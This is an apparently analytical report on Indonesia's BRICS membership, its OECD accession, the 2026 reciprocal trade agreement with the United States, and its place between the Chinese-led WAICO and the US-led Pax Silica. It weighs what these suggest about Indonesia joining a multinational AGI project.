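Brazil, Russia, India and China created BRICS in 2009, and South Africa joined a year later. Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2024. On the last day of the 2023 Johannesburg summit, reporters asked President Widodo whether Indonesia would be next. He replied that a candidate had to send a letter expressing interest, and that Indonesia had not sent one because it wanted to "review and calculate first", according to the Cabinet Secretariat's transcript, *Press Statement of President of the Republic of Indonesia* (2023). Deng and Arifianto suspect that he feared Western governments would read membership as a departure from non-alignment, though he didn't give that reason in Johannesburg.

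Prabowo took office on 20 October 2024 and within days sent his foreign minister, Sugiono, to the BRICS summit in Kazan, Russia, to begin the process of joining. On 6 January 2025 Brazil, the group's chair, announced that Indonesia was a member.

According to BRICS Brasil's *Brazil announces Indonesia as full member of BRICS* (2025), the leaders had already approved Indonesia's membership in Johannesburg, and Indonesia waited until after its 2024 elections to confirm. This is hard to reconcile with Widodo's remark that he had not applied. Perhaps the leaders had agreed to admit Indonesia whenever it asked, in which case Prabowo accepted an offer that was already open. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *Press Statement (Doorstop) by Cabinet Secretary and Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), however, Prabowo's cabinet secretary, Teddy Indra Wijaya, told reporters that the president had initiated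 Indonesia's participation.

Sugiono's official explanation, reported from Kazan in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia wants to join BRICS, ministry says* (2024), was that joining expressed the free-and-active policy and did not mean joining a bloc. He also linked membership to Prabowo's domestic goals, including food security, energy independence and reducing poverty. When Brazil made its announcement, the foreign ministry said Indonesia wanted a "more inclusive and fair" global structure (quoted in Fortune, 2025). These reasons would justify joining almost any international organisation, so analysts have looked for more specific ones.

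### Status, money, balancing or hedging

An essay in The Diplomat (2025) argues that Prabowo wanted recognition more than material gain. On this account, he sees the world as a hierarchy in which Indonesia cannot match the United States or China in power but can be seen beside them. Teddy's remarks in Rio de Janeiro support this fairly directly, though officials often talk this way after summits. He said that Prabowo wanted Indonesia to join as many organisations as possible, and that the world increasingly heard, acknowledged and respected the country. Azis (2024), in *BRICS agenda*, adds that Indonesia did not want its neighbours Malaysia and Thailand, which had also expressed interest in BRICS, to get ahead of it.

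Others cite loans from the New Development Bank as a reason for Indonesia to join BRICS. BRICS governments set up the bank in 2014 to lend for infrastructure and sustainable development, and Deng and Arifianto note that it attaches fewer political conditions to its loans than the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The loans are a good reason to buy shares in the bank but a weaker reason to join BRICS, because a country can join the bank without joining the grouping, as Bangladesh did in 2021. Prabowo said in March 2025 that Indonesia would buy shares in the bank.

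The trade figures have a similar problem. *The Brics Dilemma* (Atmosuwito, Bahari and Lungiradityo) reports that Indonesia sold $84 billion of goods other than oil and gas to the five original members in 2024, about a third of all such exports. But Indonesia made these sales before it joined, and BRICS does not lower tariffs between its members.

A third explanation is balancing, in which a state strengthens the weaker side to limit the power of the stronger. Atmosuwito and colleagues cite the Indonesian legal scholar Hikmahanto Juwana, who welcomed BRICS as a way to depend less on the OECD countries. Balancing does not easily explain why Prabowo's government was asking those same countries to admit it to the OECD.

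Darwis and Setiawan, in *Indonesia's Strategic Diplomacy and BRICS Membership*, prefer hedging as an explanation, and it fits the two applications much better. They think Indonesia gains finance, trade and influence from BRICS but risks Western pressure and being outweighed by the group's larger members. Their study relies on published documents and press reports, so it cannot show that Indonesian policymakers reasoned this way. The concept of hedging is also so broad that almost any combination of memberships on both sides would count as an example.

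Atmosuwito and colleagues try to combine these motives in one theory of how leaders decide. A leader first rejects every option that fails on the one thing he will not compromise on, even if it has other merits. He then compares the advantages and disadvantages of the remaining options. For Prabowo, they argue, that one thing is national dignity. They quote his 2023 books, in which he recalls colonial signs that barred "dogs and natives" and urges Indonesia to change from a nation of buyers into a nation of makers. In their account, staying out of BRICS failed the dignity test because it looked passive, and the trade and investment figures mattered only after that.

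The books are reasonable evidence because Prabowo published them before he decided to join BRICS. The article also relies on his speech to the 80th United Nations General Assembly, but he gave it in September 2025, eight months after Indonesia had joined, so it is not reasonable evidence. The article also includes only two options at the first step, joining BRICS or remaining passive. It treats the OECD application as a counterweight that reassured the pro-Western faction at home, and does not address whether applying to the OECD alone would have passed the test of dignity. Still, if the theory is broadly right and an AGI treaty gave Washington 52% of the votes, Prabowo might reject it before his ministers had worked out what Indonesia would gain.

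Trade with China, the New Development Bank and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing were all present in 2023, when Widodo held back from joining BRICS. The difference in 2025 was the president. Prabowo's interest in status therefore seems to best explain why Indonesia joined when it did, while hedging seems to best explain why he kept the OECD application going. If so, the founders of an AGI project might interest him more with a visible role than with a fraction of a per cent of the equity.

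### What members owe, and the 2025 statement on AI

BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so Indonesia's parliament had nothing to ratify. According to a commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, new members have no trade, finance, governance or environmental standards to meet and no binding agreements to follow. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to sovereign equality and consensus, so Indonesia can block a common position it dislikes. Nobody can force it to act on a position it has accepted.

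At the Rio summit, the first that Indonesia attended as a member, BRICS leaders also issued a separate statement on AI, which covers only non-military AI. They asked for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for an end to competing initiatives elsewhere. They declared that every country has a right to develop and use AI, and called for easier access to the technology and its "critical components", which presumably include advanced chips. They supported open-source models and opposed technical standards that keep poorer countries' firms out of the market.

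In one paragraph on AGI, the leaders wanted researchers to develop it ethically and in ways that speed up growth, especially in developing countries. They also warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new kinds of technological dependence. A project in which nine governments hold two-thirds of the votes looks a lot like that kind of concentration. An Indonesian opponent of joining the coalition could quote this paragraph in parliament, though a supporter could answer that buying a share is one way to spread control of AGI more widely.

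The statement has not restricted any of its signatories so far. Indian leaders were among its warmest supporters. Narendra Modi called it "a positive step" in *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, from India's Prime Minister's Office. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reported that BRICS foreign ministers repeated the call for UN-led governance that September, at a meeting India chaired. India still joined the US-led Pax Silica later. Indonesia and China had both agreed that governments must avoid fragmentation "at all costs", but a year after Rio they helped found another AI organisation, WAICO.

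### Washington's tariff threats

On 6 July 2025, while BRICS leaders were meeting in Rio, President Trump announced on social media that any country siding with the bloc's "anti-American policies" would pay an additional 10% tariff, with no exceptions. He had earlier threatened tariffs of 100% if the members created a rival to the dollar.

The next day, Trump sent Indonesia a letter setting its tariff at 32%, the rate he had announced in April, without the additional 10%. Later that month the two governments agreed on a lower rate. The United Arab Emirates, also a BRICS member, stayed at 10%, the lowest rate Trump was then offering most countries. India faced an additional 25%, but Deng and Arifianto explain that this was punishment for buying Russian oil. In December 2025 they described the threats of additional tariffs as "mostly empty rhetoric thus far", but expected Trump's dislike of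 BRICS to remain a source of tension.

The 2026 tariffs don't follow BRICS membership either. *US unveils new tariffs on 60 partners as Trump rebuilds trade agenda* (Seow, 2026) reports that the July tariffs ranged from 10% to 12.5% and covered China, India and the European Union. Washington had proposed a 10% rate for Indonesia and 13 other economies, and *Indonesia braces for new trade measures as US temporary tariff expires* (Juwita, 2026) links that proposal to a US investigation of alleged forced labour. Washington has penalised BRICS members for specific actions and imposed tariffs on them over trade grievances that it also has against its allies, but it has not yet penalised Indonesia for belonging to BRICS.

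### The OECD application

Widodo's government started the OECD application, and Prabowo has continued it. The OECD's governing council opened talks on 20 February 2024 and then adopted a roadmap setting out the conditions. The organisation's expert committees examine almost every area of public policy, according to the OECD's *Ministers welcome Roadmap for accession discussions with Indonesia*. In June 2025 Indonesia submitted its own assessment of how its laws compared with 240 OECD standards.

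The committees then check that assessment through questionnaires and fact-finding missions. By June 2026 Indonesia had received 20 questionnaires, according to Antara News' *Indonesia aims to finish OECD technical review by 2030* (2026). It had also presented its environmental policies to the relevant committee, which found about 60% of them in line with OECD standards. Before the council can invite Indonesia to join, the government must also sign an agreement on the OECD's legal privileges and immunities.

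On 25 November 2026 the coordinating minister for the economy, Airlangga Hartarto, announced that the OECD accession process was about 80% complete and that Indonesia aimed to join by 2028. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, who was visiting Jakarta, said the process was advancing "smoothly and rapidly", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia pushes legal overhaul as OECD accession ‘hits 80%’* (2026). The 80% is the government's figure for the technical reviews, not the share of necessary legal changes that Indonesia has made. *Bertemu Sekjen OECD, Presiden Prabowo Dorong Percepatan Aksesi Keanggotaan Penuh pada 2028* (2026) describes the reviews as under way in 24 of 25 committees.

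Three important laws, on corruption, business competition and statistics, are still in draft. The government hopes to finish the last two in 2027. It also has to make bribing foreign officials a crime in the way the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention requires. It has asked the OECD for technical help with this, according to *Prabowo Terima Sekjen OECD, Targetkan Indonesia Jadi Anggota Pertama dari ASEAN*.

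The 2028 target looks optimistic. People's Army Newspaper's *OECD opens accession discussions with Indonesia* noted when the talks began that candidates normally take five to eight years, and as recently as June the reported aim was to finish the technical review by 2030. Every existing member also has to agree, including Israel, with which Indonesia had no diplomatic relations when the talks opened, so even a perfect technical review might not be enough.

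The OECD application is better evidence than BRICS membership of what Indonesia would accept from an AGI project. Indonesia is letting foreign experts inspect its policies and is rewriting its corruption law to standards it did not help draft, with no guarantee of admission, so it could probably accept inspections of its data centres. But the OECD does not tell its members to stop trading with China, so the application does not show how Indonesia would respond to a project that did.

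### Does BRICS membership disqualify a country?

BRICS membership does not automatically bar a country from an allied AI group, though an American official might argue that it should, because members have chosen to work with China and Russia. Washington has already accepted two BRICS members, India and the United Arab Emirates, into Pax Silica without requiring them to leave BRICS. Both signed the group's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. They may have been admitted because of what they offer, since India has a huge pool of engineers and the Emirates have money and energy for data centres.

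A supply-chain declaration is a much easier test than an AGI project would be. Governments can coordinate on minerals and factories without sharing anything very secret, and if one of them proves unreliable, the others can buy elsewhere. But someone who copied the weights of an AGI system could run it without having paid to train it, and the project could not take the copy back. A founder could reasonably welcome India into Pax Silica and still refuse to let it hold the weights.

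That is a good argument for caution about where the weights go, but BRICS membership itself adds little to the danger. The members do not run shared secure networks or exchange classified information through the group. An intelligence service that wanted the weights would look for a corrupt employee or for data centre equipment it could control, and it could find either in a country outside BRICS.

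Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter programme. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from that programme, although Turkey was a NATO ally and a programme partner, because it had bought a Russian air defence system that American officials feared could collect data on the aircraft. An AGI project could likewise judge Indonesia by what it installs and whom it employs, and ask for safeguards that depend on what Indonesia receives.

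| What Indonesia receives | How it could leak | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of a model over the internet | Users train a rival model on its answers | Customer checks, usage limits and logs |
| A seat on the project's board | Officials pass on test results, plans or security details | Security clearances and a treaty on classified information |
| A licensed copy of the model in an Indonesian data centre | Staff or intruders take the weights | Approved equipment, vetted staff, inspections, and encryption keys held by the founders |

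Under Forethought's plan, a later member would not hold any weights, so Indonesia would need only the safeguards in the first row, or those in the first two rows if it bought enough equity for a board seat. Belfield's licensed domestic copies would need the safeguards in every row. Even then, the founders would only have to keep Chinese suppliers out of one well-guarded site, which Indonesia could accept far more easily than ending its AI trade with China.

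## The 2026 trade agreement with the United States

Indonesia has already agreed, on paper, to limit some of its dealings with China to suit the United States. On 19 February 2026 the two governments signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), in which Indonesia accepted obligations on data, minerals, export controls and sanctions, mainly in exchange for a lower American tariff. The treaty is the closest thing there is to a list of what alignment with Washington would require of Indonesia and what Indonesia would get in return. Indonesia has not yet carried out most of these obligations, because the agreement is not in force.

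### The bargain

The negotiations began with Trump's 32% tariff of April 2025. In a joint statement on 22 July, the two governments agreed on a framework for the treaty, and Indonesia promised to remove about 99% of its tariff barriers to American goods (American Presidency Project, 2025). The signing was then delayed. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Prabowo Finalise Trade Deal Slashing Tariff Rate to 19%*, American officials complained in late 2025 that Indonesia was backpedalling on some commitments. Airlangga, the coordinating economy minister, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, signed the agreement in Washington while Prabowo was there for the first meeting of Trump's Board of Peace.

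Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the additional US tariff on Indonesian goods could not exceed 19%, and some goods would be exempt. *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, counts 1,819 exempt products. They include palm oil, coffee, cocoa, spices and rubber, according to AP's *A new U.S. trade deal with Indonesia secures fossil fuels* (2026). Some Indonesian clothing would also avoid the additional tariff, in volumes that depend on how much American cotton and synthetic fibre Indonesia buys.

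The other American commitments are soft. The United States would work with Indonesia to streamline defence trade and would "consider" helping to finance investments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the United States may take the agreement into account when it imposes tariffs on national security grounds, and Indonesia's cooperation into account when it administers export controls. The provision on export controls matters most for AI, because American licences determine who can buy the best chips, but it does not commit the United States to anything.

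In return, Indonesia would "support and facilitate" purchases of up to $33 billion: $15 billion of energy, $13.5 billion of aircraft and related services, and $4.5 billion of farm products. That is slightly more than Indonesia's 2025 exports to the United States, which were $31 billion according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026). But the purchases would take several years, and the totals are only indicative. Indonesia would also try to arrange $10 billion of investment in the United States. It would invest in terminals on the American west coast to make US coal more competitive, even though Indonesia is the world's largest exporter of thermal coal.

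### Data, taxes and digital agreements

Article 3.1 forbids digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Indonesia could still tax the revenue of all large online platforms at the same rate, but because most of the largest are American, the United States could argue that such a tax discriminated in fact.

Article 3.4 bars Indonesia from making American companies hand over source code or other technology as a condition of doing business, except in government procurement. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Indonesia could therefore examine an American AI company's software after an accident, but could not make the company share its technology with a local partner before entering the market.

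Article 3.5 of the ART requires Indonesia to change its position on the World Trade Organization's ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. For years Indonesia, with India and South Africa, resisted making the ban permanent. It also created tariff lines for "intangible products" in case it ever wanted to charge such duties. Under the ART it would delete those tariff lines and support a permanent ban "immediately and without conditions". Indonesia was therefore willing to give up a position it shared with two other BRICS members, at least when the duties concerned had never raised any money.

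The main data clause, Article 3.2, is vague. It requires Indonesia to ensure that data can move "across trusted borders with appropriate protection", but the treaty doesn't define "trusted borders" or "appropriate protection". The specific commitments in the treaty's third annex are clearer. Indonesia must recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately under Indonesian law, a decision its regulators would otherwise make. It must also stop requiring companies to process data, particularly financial data, in Indonesia, as long as its authorities have immediate and complete access to that data.

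On cybersecurity, the main text provides only for collaboration, but again the annex goes further. Indonesia may use only communications suppliers that do not compromise the security of its networks, satellites and undersea cables. It must consult the United States about which suppliers fail this test, though the treaty doesn't give the United States the final decision. The clause names no company, but American officials have long accused Huawei, a major supplier to Indonesian mobile networks, of compromising security, and would presumably name it at the first meeting.

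Article 3.3 requires Indonesia to "communicate with the United States" before it enters a new digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Indonesia would satisfy this wording by telling Washington what it was about to sign, without waiting for an answer. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore overstates the duty when it paraphrases it as one to engage in consultations. The article does not specify who judges whether an agreement jeopardises American interests, and it attaches no penalty. Whether joining an organisation such as WAICO counts as entering a digital trade agreement is a separate question.

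Article 5.3 gives the United States more leverage over Indonesia's other trade deals. If Indonesia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential US interests, and consultations fail, the United States may terminate the ART and reimpose the April 2025 tariff. Neither this clause nor the notice requirement forbids Indonesia from signing such agreements, and neither has really been tested. JPNN's *Perjanjian Ekonomi Digital ASEAN Resmi Diteken di Manila, Indonesia Dorong Percepatan Implementasi* (2026) reports that Indonesia signed a digital economy agreement with the rest of ASEAN in November 2026. The ART was not in force, so Indonesia did not have to notify the United States.

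### Minerals and the downstreaming policy

Indonesia requires mining companies to process certain minerals domestically before exporting them, a policy officials call downstreaming. The trade agreement's annex requires Indonesia to remove restrictions on exports to the United States of "industrial commodities, including critical minerals". Read literally, this wording would exempt exports to the United States from Indonesia's ban on exporting raw ore.

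Indonesian ministers talk as though the policy will continue. Antara News reported that in October 2026 Trade Minister Budi Santoso promoted the ART to American investors and said the government was prioritising downstreaming. At the same conference, Airlangga asked for investment that adds value in Indonesia. These statements are compatible with the treaty if "industrial commodities" means refined metals and not ore, but the treaty doesn't define the term. A neighbouring clause slightly strengthens Jakarta's position by referring to American companies taking part in "mining, processing, and downstream production", though another requires Indonesia to remove "forced" processing requirements for industrial goods.

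The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) evidently thinks Indonesia has not abandoned downstreaming. In November 2026, it listed the policy among the Indonesian practices that it said justified new tariffs, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026).

Ministers can also truthfully say that American mining companies would have to obey Indonesian law. Article 6.1 entitles these companies to treatment no worse than Indonesian investors get, and does not excuse them from taxes or environmental rules. But this assurance is worth less because the treaty also requires Indonesia to change that law for American companies. Indonesia must lift its ownership limits on American investors in mining, including the rule that makes foreign owners sell part of their shares to Indonesians over time. It must also exempt American companies and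 goods from local content requirements.

The annex also requires Indonesia to hold foreign-owned processing plants to its mining quotas, to prevent "excess production" of nickel, cobalt, bauxite, copper, tin and manganese. The clause would mostly affect the Chinese firms that, as AP notes, dominate this processing. However, Indonesia sets the quotas and could set them high.

### Export controls, sanctions and matching measures

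The treaty's "Economic and National Security" part is closest to what an AGI project would require of its members. The main duties in that part and the matching part of the annex are as follows.

| Article | What Indonesia must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Match an American trade restriction on a third country with one of equivalent effect | Only to address a shared concern that both governments identify |
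| 5.1.2 | Act, when the United States asks, against foreign-owned companies in Indonesia whose unfair practices lead to underpriced exports or displace American goods | In accordance with Indonesia's national interest and laws |
| 5.2.1 | Cooperate to restrict Indonesians' dealings with people and companies on US export-control and sanctions lists | In accordance with Indonesian law |
| 5.2.2 | Screen foreign investment for national security risks | None |
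| 5.2.4 | Align with US export controls and stop Indonesian companies from undermining them | Through Indonesia's own regulatory process |
| Annex III, 5.3 | Block unauthorised re-export of American-controlled goods, share export data and punish violations | Joint enforcement only "where appropriate" |

The last row would matter most for AI chips. Anyone re-exporting an American-controlled item from Indonesia would have to show permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, or prove that the item did not need it. Indonesia would also cooperate with American checks on where the goods ended up. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require much the same of its members, so Indonesia has already signed a deal containing much of what he suggests as a condition of entry.

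Article 5.1.1 is the hardest provision to reconcile with Indonesia's free-and-active doctrine, which bars advance commitments to one power. If the United States restricts imports from a third country and notifies Indonesia, Indonesia "shall" adopt an equivalent measure. This applies only to concerns "identified by the Parties", so Indonesia could still judge each case for itself and decline to act if it did not agree that the concern was shared. But it would be refusing a government that could raise tariffs on Indonesian goods, since Article 7.3 lets either side impose additional tariffs for economic or national security reasons.

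The sanctions clause is also loosely worded. Indonesia would cooperate "with a view to restricting" dealings with listed companies, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to stop them. The duty in 5.2.4 is firmer, as Indonesia must ensure that its companies do not "backfill", or sell a customer what American companies are barred from selling it.

### The court ruling and the delay in ratifying

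The agreement lost much of its basis on 20 February, the day after it was signed, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. These included the tariff that the agreement was meant to reduce. The agreement's 19% limit applies only to the tariff in Trump's order of April 2025, not to tariffs under other laws.

The administration has since been rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to respond to unfair foreign practices (The National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026). Indonesia already faces a 10% tariff over forced labour. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a second tariff of up to 18% over excess industrial capacity. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) reports that this could rise to 25% if USTR finds the consultations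 and Indonesia's existing commitments unsatisfactory. The second tariff would not stack on the first, but Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) notes that the official notices give no method for combining them.

USTR intends to cap the new tariffs at the levels in its trade deals, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump unveils new tariffs over excess industrial capacity* (2026), so the ART still has some value. Keeping Washington satisfied could now reduce Indonesia's tariff by up to seven percentage points. Vietnam, which has no finished agreement, could lower its proposed rate from 35% to 20% by completing one. But good relations don't remove the tariff, since even treaty allies Japan and South Korea would pay up to 15%.

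Indonesian officials have contradicted one another about whether the proposed tariff rates are final. On 26 November a foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not. The next day Airlangga said that 18% was final, according to JPNN's *Tarif ART AS Final 18 Persen*, and that ratification would follow soon after the two sides had settled the matter. The foreign ministry was right about the tariff, because USTR is accepting comments until 5 January 2027 and will hold a hearing from 25 January.

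As of 4 December 2026, Indonesia has signed the ART but not ratified it. In August, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen* (Ariesta, 2026) reported that the government hoped to complete the tariff deal this year. Unless the two governments choose another date, the treaty takes effect 90 days after they notify each other that their legal procedures are complete, so even if they do so this month, it will not take effect until March 2027. The talks officials have described since the court ruling mostly concern the tariff. Officials have not announced any change to Indonesia's obligations, though the two governments can amend the text by agreement.

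Indonesia can ratify a trade agreement more quickly when it wants to. It ratified one with Canada by presidential regulation and notified Ottawa in October, with the agreement due to take effect on 1 December, according to JPNN's *Bertemu Mendag Kanada di Manila, Menko Airlangga Pastikan ICA-CEPA Berlaku Akhir Tahun* (2026). The ART is harder to ratify because the procedure includes consultations with the House of Representatives, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. It also seems to need an act of parliament under the 2000 law because of the new legal norms it creates. Even if Prabowo ratified it by regulation, parliament would still have to amend the labour law as the annex requires.

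### Is it only a trade agreement?

The main criticism is that Indonesia has tied itself to American economic security policy and received little in return. *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, by the law firm DFDL, reports that analysts find the text "heavily one-sided" because clauses beginning "Indonesia shall" far outnumber those that bind the United States. It says the promise to lift export restrictions raises concerns about sovereignty, and advises companies to treat the agreement as "live but contested". It also says a defence cooperation partnership signed in April 2026 gives the trade deal a security side.

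The treaty is one-sided. Apart from joint duties, its main body commits the United States only to apply the agreed tariff, set up the textile scheme, work on defence trade and consider financing. The leaders also signed a separate document about a new golden age for "the US-Indonesian Alliance", according to Reuters' *Indonesia signs trade deal with Trump admin, tariffs slashed to 19%*. Indonesian diplomats would not normally use the word "alliance".

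Airlangga defended the deal, saying it "respects the sovereignty of both countries". He told reporters that the United States had dropped its requests for non-economic provisions, including ones on nuclear reactors and the South China Sea. The Cabinet Secretariat said that articles on border defence and security were also dropped, and that what remains is "purely related to trade".

This is only partly accurate. The treaty does not mention the South China Sea, which was a real success for Indonesia, but the annex still has Indonesia working with the United States and Japan towards small nuclear reactors, starting with a project in West Kalimantan. Article 5.3 also requires Indonesia to combat transshipment and sign a further agreement on duty evasion, although Airlangga said that the deal did not regulate the transshipment of Chinese goods because Indonesia has no such business. Greer didn't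 see it as purely a trade deal. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump Announcing a Trade Deal*, he says that it advances American "economic and national security interests".

The government has a stronger case when the agreement is compared with the alternatives. A 32% tariff would have hurt exporters, and some of the purchases are fuel that Indonesia would have imported anyway. American investment could also reduce Indonesia's dependence on Chinese processing firms. Kevin Zongzhe Li of the Asia Society Policy Institute told AP that the agreement gives American firms "a real shot" at a sector where Chinese companies moved first. Prabowo offered Indonesia as a "bridge" and an "honest broker" between great powers, according to The Independent's *Indonesia's president reaches a trade deal with US*. Indonesia would find it difficult to play that role while enforcing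 one side's export controls.

The critics are right about what the agreement says, but it would bind Indonesia less than they fear. Several of the most intrusive clauses leave room for Indonesian law or judgement, and disputes go first to a bilateral council, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Indonesia, US Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement to Deepen Economic Cooperation*. Either government can leave on 30 days' notice. If Indonesia left or did not cooperate, it would face whatever tariff Washington then chose to impose.

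### What a signature under tariff pressure is worth

Indonesia accepted firm obligations on American goods, companies and data, but most of its obligations on dealings with third countries are qualified. An AGI project could probably get Indonesia to accept tracking of American chips, inspections and limits on re-export. But even under threat of a 32% tariff, Indonesia did not agree to anything as strict about China as the cut-off in AI-related trade that Forethought's plan could require.

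Signing the ART to escape a tariff does not show that Indonesia wants to join a coalition. But an AGI project might rely on similar pressure, since Indonesia could face the same cut-off itself. The ART suggests that Indonesia would sign under such a threat, after some delay, and then carry out its promises slowly.

Indonesia's response to the Supreme Court ruling is a rough test of how far the pressure explains its signature. After the ruling, Jakarta could have ratified the treaty anyway if it wanted alignment for its own sake, or abandoned it without legal penalty if it had merely given in. It has done neither in nine months, and seems to be waiting to learn what tariff it will face. The test is imperfect because the pressure never fully went away. USTR opened its investigation into excess capacity on 11 March, less than three weeks after the ruling.

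Tariff pressure has also pushed Indonesia towards other partners. Airlangga said in November that changing US tariff policies had sped up Indonesia's trade agreement with the European Union, according to Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026). If an AGI project recruited members by threatening to exclude them, they might likewise sign while looking for another supplier.

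The founders of a long-term project would learn more from what Indonesia does after ratification, when it would have to set up investment screening, penalise illegal re-exports and share its export data. Outsiders could check all of these before trusting it with anything they could not take back. Indonesia also has reason to be wary, because it accepted a long list of obligations in exchange for a limit on a tariff that a court struck down the next day, and the United States is now preparing a similar tariff under a different law. Before joining an AGI project, Indonesia could reasonably ask for American promises that Congress had approved or that the other founders could enforce.

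## The Chinese-led and US-led AI organisations

On 16 July 2026 Indonesia signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. It was also still in talks with Washington about Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, but had not signed. This is the closest case to an invitation from an AGI project, although both organisations ask far less of their members than an AGI project would.

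### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the Chinese-led organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, held annually in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). At the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed the agreement that set it up, among them Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Malaysia. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most delegations did not sign.

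Indonesia moved quickly at the end. Prabowo gave the order at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, and Airlangga, his coordinating economy minister, signed three days later, according to Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). Officials may have been preparing for months, since China had announced the plan a year earlier.

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its own legal personality and a headquarters in Shanghai. Its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter, to a "people-centered" approach, and to AI that develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, discloses little else about the charter. Neither the ministry nor Antara describes any governing organs, voting rule, membership fee or penalty, or mentions a duty to buy Chinese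 systems or limit dealings with the United States. A host government has good reason to leave burdens out of a press release, but the known commitments are so general that Indonesia could meet them by doing what it already does.

The benefits are equally general. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) describes membership as a way to get training, infrastructure and a bigger role in AI governance. Airlangga said Indonesia would help bridge the AI gap between rich and poor countries. China has not published how much money or computing capacity each member will get.

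Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By September, The Jakarta Post put the membership at 37 states, including seven of ASEAN's eleven members: Indonesia, Brunei, Malaysia, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar.

### Pax Silica

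Seven governments launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The State Department runs it. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories agree to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models" (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect sensitive technologies from undue influence. They do not name China, but few readers have doubted that they mean dependence on China.

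The declaration is not binding. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and the word "shall" does not appear. They will only "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI advances, which would interest Indonesia most. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but reports criticism that it is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

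By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Other counts differ by one or two, probably because only some include the European Union. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian signatories.

At a second summit, in June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to The National. About ten of the 35 had not signed the original declaration, so a country can take part in Pax Silica's events and even sign one of its texts without being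 a member in the usual sense.

On 15 November 2026 ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the original seven plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which commits the signatories to a common understanding of what they must protect. It covers two things:

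- sensitive technologies, defined as those whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give a military, intelligence or economic advantage over the participants;
- critical infrastructure, including ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that run them.

The ten also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five. One would work on policies that favour innovation, another on getting important industries to use AI, and a third on keeping AI secure and resilient. The other two would deal with supply chains, one with cooperation in general and one with security hubs and "safe harbors". Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that the text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because President Trump has renamed AI by executive order. According to a footnote in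 the text, the new term just means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", although Qatar, the Emirates and India had joined one or two months after the launch. The ten signatories did not include Sweden, which joined Pax Silica in March, or any country that joined later. Pax Silica seems to be splitting into an inner group that sets the terms and an outer group that signs afterwards. If Indonesia joined now, it would presumably start in the outer group, whereas it counts as a founder of WAICO.

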